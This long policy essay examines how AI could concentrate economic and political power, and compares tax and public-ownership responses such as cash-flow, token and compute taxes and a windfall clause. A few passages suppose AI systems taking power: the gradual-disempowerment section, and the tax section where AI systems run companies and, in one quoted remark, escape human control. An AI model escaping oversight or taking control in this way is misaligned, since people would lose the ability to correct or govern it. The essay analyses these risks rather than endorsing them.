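A company can have power over a government without donating to politicians if the government depends on its products. Campaign Legal Center mentions Palantir, which builds custom AI systems for government agencies, including in defense. If a tax office ran its fraud detection on one company's system, and moving to a rival would cost $300 million and take two years, the supplier could charge up to $300 million more than the rival before the office had a financial reason to leave. The supplier might also ask for a softer rule on liability, and officials who needed the system to work during tax season would find it hard to refuse.

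Investment creates a similar dependence. The five largest US technology firms are forecast to invest the equivalent of about 2% of annual US output in 2026, though some of that spending happens abroad. A government that slowed data center construction would risk lower growth just before an election. Amodei thinks data centers already tie the interests of technology companies to those of the US government in a way that can produce "perverse incentives". As evidence, he cites technology companies' reluctance to criticize the government and the government's support for extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI. The evidence is suggestive, but a government that sincerely believed in light regulation would act much the same way. Amodei's company has also opposed some of those policies.

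Taxes could deepen the dependence. When income moves from wages to profits, a government has to collect more from companies and shareholders to maintain its revenue. If a handful of AI companies fund a large part of the budget, a threat by one of them to move abroad is also a threat to funding for hospitals and pensions. This is one reason it matters whether the profits go to five companies or five thousand, even if total tax receipts are the same.

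AI companies also depend on the government, because they need permits, electricity, export licenses and government contracts. Campaign Legal Center reports that the AI industry and other donors gave millions to President Trump's inaugural fund, and it believes they received influence over policy in return. The companies may have donated to buy the government's favor, or because they were afraid of losing it. If the companies and the government need each other, they may form an alliance that voters and smaller competitors can't easily break.

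### States that need workers less

Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, and serve in the army and police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do even more than voting to keep states responsive. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that states became more inclusive because they relied on their people for money and soldiers. The need for skilled workers also gave countries a reason to build schools for everybody.

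Suppose a government spends 10 on schools, which raises its citizens' future pay by 50, and it taxes pay at 30%. It gets back 15, so the schools more than pay for themselves. If AI takes over most skilled work and schooling raises pay by only 10, the government gets back 3. The schools now cost it 7, and it will keep them only if voters insist or its leaders care. (These numbers are invented too.)

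Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem "the intelligence curse" in their 2025 essay series of the same name. They compare it with the resource curse, in which the governments of countries rich in oil or minerals often do little for ordinary people. A ruler who lives off an oil field needs some engineers and guards, but he can stay rich even if most of the population is poor and uneducated. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a much larger scale, because companies and governments that get their income from AI will have little reason to invest in people.

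Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to AI systems themselves, leaving even wealthy owners and politicians with little control. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order or stand aside while a government falls, but automated forces might do neither. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law was. Problems in one area would spread to others, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to weaken laws that protected the remaining workers. Kulveit and colleagues admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

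This argument depends on a degree of automation that hasn't happened. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, workers would receive about 45% of US income, so the government would still collect a great deal of tax from them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because a slow process gives voters, unions and courts many chances to interrupt it.

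Pensioners are the hardest case for the theory to explain. Most don't work, they can't be soldiers, and they often cost the government more than they pay in tax, yet few politicians in a democracy dare to cut their pensions. Their votes seem to be enough to protect them. Norway, too, remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions, and oil never replaced the rest of its economy as AI might. Supporters of the theory could also reply that votes count only while the people with weapons respect the result. On this view, automating the army and police is more dangerous for democracy than automating offices, and a government could restrict military and police automation without giving up cheaper office work.

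### Private decisions with public consequences

AI companies also make decisions that would normally belong to a public body. Anthropic, for example, restricted the release of its Mythos models. Even if the safety reason was good, the organizations it left out had no vote, and the company's other owners can't overrule the founders, who hold a majority of shareholder votes.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes how a few companies could set the terms on which everyone produces and sells information. A news article costs money to write but almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. AI weakens the remaining protections by making it much easier to extract the useful parts of public text. Only companies with enough computing power and capital can then earn much from new information.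 These companies decide which journalists and researchers to pay, without being accountable to voters.

Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone will work, because AI companies have too much political capital. They want an exemption from antitrust law so that writers, scientists and other producers can bargain as a group. That would give individuals some leverage, but it would also permit a kind of cartel, and small developers might be less able to afford its prices than Google or OpenAI.

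Private companies have always made decisions that affect the public, such as which diseases a drug company studies. How much this matters for AI depends on how long a company's decisions remain effective. If an open-weight model with similar abilities appears three months later, the original developer's choices about access or acceptable use have limited effect. The open-weight model protects people against the developer's bad decisions, but it also undoes good ones, such as a refusal to help with cyberattacks.

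### How experts rank the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new precautions, then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

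| Risk | Average severity (1–5), no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive race between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralization ranked fourth for severity. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% named it, placing it second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The experts expected practical precautions to more than halve the chance of catastrophe from a competitive race, but to help less with power centralization. One explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that this is hard to reverse by technical means.

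The exact ranking means little because the gap between first and fourth place is only 0.02 points on a five-point scale. The 18.0% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. The category also combines concentrated power with unequal benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of income and others of dictatorship. "Catastrophe" covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and an intangible harm on the scale of civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

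The experts may also be too pessimistic. Some nominated themselves, and people who choose to study a risk tend to take it seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The study is decent evidence that specialists consider concentrated power one of the main risks of AI, but its 18% estimate for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is unreliable.

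### Voters, rivals and the courage of politicians

In the 2026 midterms, the AI industry's political spending mostly failed in competitive races. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the crypto and AI industries together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

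Very rich individuals did badly in elections too. Gioino (2026) reports in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races. But a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the day after the election.

These defeats show that voters can beat a well-funded industry on an issue they care about, but the money may still have bought something. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. The super PACs also avoided most of the close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general elections. The rest went largely to primaries and safe seats, where a donation may buy gratitude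 from someone who is going to win regardless. Fairshake's supposed success rate of about 92% comes mostly from backing favorites. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Voters also have more influence over decisions that are easy to notice. A data center is large and uses a lot of electricity, so people who live near it notice it and can vote against it. A clause about how companies must report safety test results is much harder to notice, and lobbyists may be the only people outside government who read it.

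Competition between companies provides another check. Public First exists to oppose Leading the Future, and the two networks spent more than $21 million against each other over a single seat. Rivals have good reason to expose each other's bad behavior, but they are less of a check on questions where they agree. All large AI companies would probably rather not pay a special tax on AI profits, for instance, and no comparable super PAC represents the customer service agents whose jobs these companies may replace.

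Governments can also overrule a company. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare (2026), a legal publication. Anthropic resumed selling them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Anthropic was spending record amounts on lobbying that quarter and still had to comply, which is evidence against the claim that AI companies already control the US government. The episode shows that the government has power over these companies, but it is weaker evidence that the government will use that power well when the public interest requires it.

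### The danger of too much government power

The June order also shows why some people fear the remedy more than the problem. A government that can take a company's main product off the market within days can use that threat to win favors or silence criticism. An executive order that month had asked companies to cooperate voluntarily before releasing new models and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Formal licensing would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal. Under informal pressure, a company's best protection may be good relations with the president, which strengthens the alliance between government and industry that worries Amodei.

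Government control of AI is more dangerous when the same officials also run the police and the army. A company with a monopoly on AI can overcharge its customers and lobby for bad laws, but it can't arrest anyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could help a state watch its citizens and predict protests. If a government took over the leading AI developers to stop them from becoming too powerful, it would combine their economic power with its own power to use force, and the next government would inherit both.

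Taxing AI profits and sharing the money would reduce inequality, but a state that lived mainly off those profits would resemble the oil states that Drago and Laine describe. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about governments that depend on taxing AI companies instead of workers. People would receive an income but lose the leverage they have when the government depends on them, and officials could threaten to cut payments to a group that opposed them.

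Drago and Laine therefore want to spread AI itself as well as the money it earns. They favor tools that make people more productive over tools that replace them, safety measures that don't require central control, and stronger democratic institutions. But some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, may require somebody to have the authority to stop a model from spreading. Independent courts, published reasons and time limits would make that authority harder to abuse, though they would also make it slower to use in an emergency.

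## Taxing the gains from AI

Governments that live mainly on taxes on pay collect less when workers receive a smaller share of the economy's income. Suppose a country has an income of 100, and its government taxes pay at 30% and income from capital at 15%. If AI cuts the labor share from 60% to 30%, revenue falls from 24 to 19.5, even though the country is as rich as before. (The numbers are invented.)

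| | Pay | Capital income | Tax on pay | Tax on capital income | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share of 60% | 60 | 40 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Labor share of 30% | 30 | 70 | 9 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Labor share of 30%, income up 23% | 36.9 | 86.2 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 24 |

Income has to grow by about 23% before the government collects 24 again. Even then, its revenue is a smaller share of the economy, and much of what it buys, such as nurses' work, gets more expensive as a country gets richer.

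### The US budget

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that the government would collect only about 15% of the extra capital income that AI generates. The estimate uses a tax rate of 10% on new investments that earn just a normal return, and 28% on existing assets and economic rent. It averages the two rates to get 19%, then subtracts 4 points for evasion. The richest fifth of households, who would receive most of this income, pay an average of 25.9% on all their income.

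The lower rate makes a big difference to the national debt. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI raises productivity growth by a percentage point a year for 30 years, and all the extra income goes to capital that the richest fifth own. Federal debt then reaches 126% of GDP, compared with 175% in the official projection. If the extra income were a mix of pay and profits, which the government could tax at 25.9%, debt would fall from today's 101% to 81%.

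*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, concludes that an exceptional productivity boom could cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%. It also finds an improvement in a milder scenario. Both results are probably too optimistic. In the boom, lower-taxed capital income, longer retirements and other side effects could cancel more than half of the gain. In the milder scenario, about three quarters of the improvement comes from assuming that federal programs grow more slowly than the economy, and Congress has rarely let that happen for long.

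The AI industry currently pays little corporate income tax. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal income tax because they aren't profitable. Ramzanali also cites estimates of the effective rates that larger companies pay, including 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against an official rate of 21%. Some of the unpaid tax is only delayed. A company that deducts the whole cost of a data center at once pays less tax this year and more in later years, when it has none of that cost left to deduct. But the delay can last as long as the company keeps building more every year.

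### Rent and the normal return

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which taxes could replace taxes on pay. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Brookings notes that Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Some of their advice, such as not taxing computing hardware for now, would suit AI companies, but it also follows from a standard 1971 result in tax theory.

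They first distinguish economic rent from the normal return. In the earlier example, a company that invested 1,000 needed 100 a year for a normal return. If it earns just that and the government takes 40%, its investors are left with 60 and may spend their money or invest it abroad instead. If it earns 250, a 40% tax on the 150 of rent takes 60 and leaves them with 190, so they still invest.

A cash-flow tax can collect a share of the rent without anyone having to calculate the rent itself. Companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but can't deduct interest. With a 40% tax, the government in effect refunds 400 of a 1,000 investment, so the company puts in only 600 of its own money. If the project pays 1,100 a year later, which is just a normal return, the company pays 440 in tax and keeps 660. That is 10% more than it put in, the same return it would earn without the tax.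 If the project pays 1,250, the government receives 500. It needed 440 to earn a normal return on its 400, so the additional 60 is its 40% share of the rent.

This works only if the government shares losses too. When a project fails completely, the government has to lose its 400, and few politicians would want to send a large check to a failed AI company. Most tax systems instead let a company deduct its losses from future profits, which doesn't help a company that never makes a profit.

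Taxing only the winners is risky because a huge profit may just be the reward for an investment that was likely to fail. If ten AI start-ups each raise 100, nine fail and the tenth pays back 1,100, investors as a group put in 1,000 and get back 1,100. That is a normal return of 10%, so they earn no rent. But the tenth start-up, viewed alone, seems to have earned a rent of 990, because its investors needed only 110 for a normal return. A 40% tax on that 990 would take 396, leaving investors as a group with 704 of their 1,000. If they expected the tax, they wouldn't fund any of the ten.

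Some rents are easier to identify. Korinek and Lockwood mention land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, and datasets that nobody can copy. The government can tax what owners earn from these things without reducing their supply. A chip company with a long-lasting near-monopoly is a harder case, because part of its profit pays for research it did years ago.

### From taxing pay to taxing spending

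A government can't make up for a falling labor share by raising the tax on pay forever, because people work less as the tax rises. Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most that such a tax can raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labor share and ε measures how much less people work when a tax lowers their take-home pay. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. Collecting those amounts would require tax rates of 77% or more, which no government is likely to try.

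Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue. A tax on spending reaches money from any source, including wages, dividends and the sale of shares. A 25% tax on purchases leaves a worker who earns 100 with 80 worth of goods, just as a 20% tax on her pay would. The tax on purchases also reduces the buying power of existing wealth by a fifth.

A steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, unlike a tax on the normal return. With the 25% tax, someone with 100 can buy goods worth 80 before tax today. If she saves the money for a year at 10%, she has 110 and can buy goods worth 88, so she still earns 10% by waiting. If the government took half of her return instead, she would earn only 5%. Korinek and Lockwood show that replacing a tax on the normal return with a consumption tax can leave everyone at least as well off, though they assume in their proof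 that anyone can borrow freely and that people's earning power stays constant.

In a limiting case of Korinek and Lockwood's model, where nobody works and people differ only in wealth, the best policy is to tax consumption as heavily as possible and share the money equally. Governments can raise consumption taxes only so far, because people evade them or do more for themselves at home. Once a government reaches that limit, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return as a second-best way to reduce inequality. They roughly estimate that replacing all current US taxes with a consumption tax would already require a rate of about 37.5%.

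Poorer people spend more of their income than rich people do, so a flat consumption tax takes a larger share of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood answer that the government can return the money as equal payments, or tax the difference between each person's income and savings at progressive rates. Neither approach would tax a fortune that a founder keeps in her company's shares until somebody spent it, and in the meantime it could give her control of the company and political influence.

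### If AI systems keep the proceeds

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more speculative future, in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of their earnings in more data centers and power plants. Hardly any of that money would fund human consumption, so a consumption tax would collect little from it. The government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, including the normal return.

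They compare the problem to harvesting a forest, where a bigger harvest now means fewer trees later. In their simple case, the best yearly tax rate on the capital equals people's discount rate, the rate at which they value the future less than the present. Economists often put this at about 4%. At that rate, if an AI system's capital grows from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, the government takes 48 and leaves 1,152 to keep growing. More patient societies have lower discount rates, so they would take less.

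The general idea is more useful than the exact rate, because the rate depends on an assumption about how willing people are to give up consumption now for more of it later. The 4% comes from a convenient version of that assumption. With a version that Korinek and Lockwood think fits the evidence better, and the same 20% growth, the best rate is about 11%.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl questions whether taxation would mean much in that world. He asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let anyone tax them. If people are still in charge, he thinks they could tax capital without much worry, because slightly slower investment would matter little amid such abundance.

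Weinzierl also thinks the standard theory leaves out a good reason to tax capital today. Most rich countries tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, although the theory mostly advises against it. He suggests they do so because these taxes help the public see the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth more than the investment they discourage. Nobody has a good way of measuring legitimacy, but the argument does apply to the founder who never spends her fortune and so would pay no consumption tax on it. He considers displaced workers a more urgent problem than the choice of tax base, and prefers subsidies for work to a basic income.

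### Taxing capital income now

Lawmakers could also tax capital income more effectively, whether or not it comes from AI, as Gordon and Patel recommended in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* in August 2026. They argue that a special tax on AI can't both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, because the more it reduces the use of AI, the less there is to tax. Higher taxes on capital income would bring in revenue even if AI's profits went to unexpected businesses, such as insurance companies or hospital chains.

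Capital gains are an obvious place to start because much AI wealth consists of shares that have risen in value. In the United States, an investor owes tax on the increase only when she sells. If her shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion, selling them means owing tax on $999 million. She can instead live on loans against the shares and keep them until she dies, and her heirs will owe no income tax on that gain. Dynan and colleagues assume that deferral and this inheritance rule reduce the effective rate on capital gains to about 9%. They also cite an estimate that billionaires in California paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025.

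Repealing the inheritance rule would be simpler than taxing wealth every year, because the government would only need to value the shares once. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, also wants to tax AI wealth as it builds up or when heirs receive it. But some of the wealth would still go untaxed, because rich people can move and investors can put their money in other countries. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, disputes that the US tax code favors capital over labor. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, prefers shifting toward taxes on consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood do.

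Ending the corporate income tax deduction for interest would raise more revenue without discouraging worthwhile investment. US companies can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately and also deduct the interest on money they borrowed to buy it. Suppose a company borrows 1,000 at 10% to buy chips that pay back 1,100 a year later, so the project only breaks even. At a tax rate of 21%, the deduction for the chips saves the company 210 now. A year later it owes 231 on its receipts, minus 21 for the interest deduction, which leaves 210. The government has collected nothing on net and has in effect given the company an interest-free loan of 210 for a year. Without the interest deduction, the corporate tax would work much like a cash-flow tax.

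### Comparing the taxes

The table compares the main proposals. Who bears a tax often differs from who sends the money to the government, so the third column is partly a judgment.

| Tax | What the government taxes | Who probably bears it | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess-profits or cash-flow tax | Profit above a normal return | Shareholders | Report the profit in another country |
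| Capital gains tax | The rise in value of shares and other assets | Shareholders | Hold the shares until death and borrow against them |
| Token tax | Use of an AI model | Customers, or shareholders if the supplier is a monopolist | Buy from abroad, or run an open-weight model |
| Compute tax | Chips, data centers or computing time | AI users, and chip makers while chips are scarce | Build data centers abroad |
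| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Businesses that use robots, and their customers | Redesign the machine so that it doesn't count |
| Digital services tax | Sales of digital services in the country | Mostly customers in the country | Hard to avoid, but other countries may retaliate |

Who bears a token tax depends on how much AI suppliers compete. In the earlier example, AI does a task at a cost of 5 and a worker costs 100. If suppliers compete and the government charges 10 per task, the price rises from 5 to 15 and customers pay the whole tax. A monopolist that already charges 99 can't raise its price above 100 without losing the sale to a worker, so its shareholders bear almost all of the tax. The market for language models currently looks more like the competitive case, so customers would probably pay most of a token tax.

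Korinek and Lockwood would charge a token tax to people who use a chatbot at home but exempt businesses. Suppose AI can do a job for 95 and a worker can do it for 100. If businesses paid a 10% tax, AI would cost 104.50, so the employer would hire the worker. The job would then cost 5 more than necessary, and the government would collect nothing. The tax is therefore a bad way to raise money, though it might please someone who wants to slow automation. When businesses do pay the tax, it can also accumulate, because one company includes it in its prices and the next adds more tax on top.

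The exemption greatly shrinks the tax base. Even a worldwide 10% tax on the estimated $14.2 billion of consumer spending in 2025 would have raised only about $1.4 billion. A general value-added tax (VAT) raises far more. Businesses reclaim the VAT on their purchases, so only the final customer bears the tax, but it still reaches the AI that businesses use. If a bank uses AI to write software for a shop, the tax eventually applies to what the shop sells. A country with a good VAT therefore hardly needs a special tax on AI services. The United States has no VAT, although most states have sales taxes.

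A compute tax applies to equipment that businesses use, and Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Gordon and Patel add that the tax base shrinks as companies learn to train models with less computing. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also opposes the tax. By contrast, taxing the economic rent of a chip company such as Nvidia would not weaken its incentive to make chips.

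Korinek and Lockwood object to a robot tax for the same reason, but they don't extend that objection to taxing services that robots provide to consumers, such as cleaning a home. The base of a robot tax is also hard to define. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "What counts as one robot?" If a factory arm counts, perhaps a dishwasher should too, and manufacturers would soon design machines that fall just outside the legal definition.

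Tokens are little better as a tax base. The bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey, 2026). A hard mathematical problem can fit into one such unit and require hours of computing, while a holiday photo can fill hundreds of units and require very little. A fixed charge per token also takes a larger share of the price as prices fall. At $1 per million tokens, it is 10% of a $10 price but 50% of a $2 price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids that problem.

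### Proposals in Congress

Most of the AI tax bills introduced in 2026 would tax AI as a business input. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced one in August that would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise when unemployment is above 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Casar told the New York Times that he included both measures so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by redefining the token, TaxProf Blog reports. A company that uses an open-weight model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to Casar's office.

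At the starting rate of 3%, the tax would raise about $750 million a year from OpenAI, based on its annualized revenue in March 2026. Federal spending apart from defense and interest is more than $5 trillion. The tax could raise much more in a crisis, but it would then be highest just when companies were struggling.

Several other proposals concern data centers:

- Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July to stop companies from deducting the full cost of AI data centers immediately.
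- Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed the same change in August, together with an end to other tax breaks and a new tax on data center operators' receipts. In October he followed up with draft bills, which also included aid for displaced workers, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*.
- Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, wants to charge large data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year.

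Warner and Wyden's bills would end immediate deductions for data centers, whereas a cash-flow tax would keep them and end the deduction for interest. The bills would reduce the subsidy for borrowing, but they would also tax the normal return on data centers that companies build with their own money. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, which favors lower taxes on investment, expects the bills to push data centers abroad. She also quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who wants to end the industry's special subsidies and predicts that companies will build data centers in the United States without them.

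Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that three AI companies would pay in shares, giving the public a stake in them. Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centers' energy use. All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Some business leaders have also supported higher taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates called for taxes on tokens and robots, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax. In June 2026 Dario Amodei suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). His suggestion is more credible because a higher capital gains tax would cost him a lot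 of money, but the condition he set may take years to meet. When Fortune asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether they supported the taxes and ownership plans in Congress, neither answered.

### Profits that move abroad

An AI company can move its profits more easily than a steel company can, because its most valuable asset, the model, is a file. Suppose a developer sells the foreign rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax. It charges the subsidiary 10 a year for rights that earn 100, so the subsidiary keeps 90 in untaxed profit. The law requires a price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but no unrelated company has ever bought the rights to a frontier model on such terms, so tax officials have little to compare it with.

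The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021, makes shifting profits to tax havens less rewarding. If a large multinational pays less than 15% in one country, other countries can collect the difference. A French company that moved 90 of profit to a tax haven could owe France up to 13.50. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt US-based groups, which include most of the largest AI companies, from the main rules for collecting that difference, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. A country can still apply the 15% minimum to profits these groups report there.

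Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the minimum tax rate for the most profitable companies. This would make it harder for AI companies to play countries off against each other, but it would need the support of the United States, which recently obtained an exemption from the existing rules. A higher minimum also wouldn't necessarily help countries that use AI but have no AI companies, because the revenue goes mainly to the countries where companies have their headquarters or report their profits.

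A small country might buy AI services worth 1,000 a year from a foreign supplier that makes a profit of 400 on them. If the supplier has no office there, the country typically collects no corporate tax on that profit. A 3% digital services tax on the sales would raise 30. If consumers buy 300 of the services, a 20% VAT on those would raise 60. The other 700 would be taxed indirectly, through the prices of what local businesses make with AI. Many countries already require foreign sellers of digital services to register and charge VAT.

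Digital services taxes can provoke retaliation because most of the companies that pay them are American. Canada gave up its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A VAT that treats local and foreign suppliers alike is harder to attack as discrimination, but because it applies to all suppliers, local customers bear most of it.

In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez recommend a token tax partly because a country can charge it where people use AI, regardless of where the model runs. Foreign suppliers would therefore owe the tax too, which answers the objection, repeated by The AI Daily Brief, that American customers would switch to them to avoid it. The tax would be harder to enforce on companies that run models themselves. A tax office can find a supplier that invoices thousands of customers, but a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers buys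 no tokens. Officials would have to monitor the bank's computers to tax its use of AI, whereas the ordinary tax on its profits applies however it does the work.

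## Giving the public a stake in AI companies

OpenAI pays no federal income tax because it makes no profit, yet investors valued it at $852 billion in 2026. A government that owned 5% of its shares would have an asset worth about $43 billion. The price of a share already reflects the profits investors expect, and its owner can sell it before those profits arrive.

The owner also loses money when investors turn out to be wrong. If the government holds 5% of a company worth 1,000, its stake is worth 50. The stake rises to 150 if the company triples in value and falls to nothing if the company fails. Unlike a tax, shares may also give the government votes in the company. A stake in a parent company covers its subsidiaries in every country, so moving profits to a tax haven doesn't reduce the public's part of them.

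A stake without voting rights is much like a tax. If a company pays out all its profit, a 5% stake raises as much as an extra 5% tax on its after-tax profit. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to the idea of a public stake with "JUST. TAX. THEM.", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

The main designs differ in nearly every respect:

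| Design | Who pays in | Who controls the shares | Who receives money, and when | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign up | No shares change hands | Causes that benefit humanity, once a company's profits are enormous | Academic proposal |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Leading US developers, 5% of their shares each | Undecided | American households, on terms still undecided | Early talks |
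| Sanders bill | Large AI companies, 50% of their shares | Seven commissioners | The American public, each year, if Congress approves | In committee, lapses in January 2027 |
| Stakes like the one in Intel | Companies that make a deal with the government | The government | The government, when it sells or the company pays dividends | Real for chips and minerals, only an idea for AI developers |
| Capital accounts | Government, perhaps with AI companies' shares | Investment funds | Account holders, when they withdraw | Accounts exist for children, expansion is a proposal |

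### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount would rise in brackets, like income tax, based on the company's profit as a share of world output.

| Part of the company's profit | Share it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
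| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

World output is very roughly $120 trillion, so the lowest threshold is about $120 billion. Nvidia earns $261 billion a year at its October-quarter rate, so if it had signed the clause, it would already owe about $1.4 billion a year, or half a percent of its profit. But in Goldstein and Salib's 2045 scenario, where four AI companies each earn $100 billion in a $672 trillion economy, none of them would owe anything. The clause would help if a few companies made colossal profits, but it would do little if AI enriched owners in general.

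Companies might sign because the promise costs little as long as a windfall seems unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of the $5 trillion outcome and put the expected cost, discounted to the present, at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think US law would allow the promise because of this low expected cost, since courts judge a company's gift by what its managers could expect at the time.

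Companies may be tempted to abandon the promise once it starts to matter, because that is also when it becomes expensive. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit. It dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies may look for loopholes, and that taxes might be better overall. But their clause needs no legislation, and the money can go to people in any country, whereas the other designs here would pay only Americans. No leading developer had publicly signed such a clause by 2025. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it was ready to pay its "fair share", which is much vaguer than what the clause would require.

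### OpenAI's fund and the White House

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people who own no investments, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The plan became more definite in July, when The Decoder, relying on the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI wanted all leading US developers to put 5% of their shares into a common fund modeled on Alaska's. Households might instead receive shares through "Trump accounts", the investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025.

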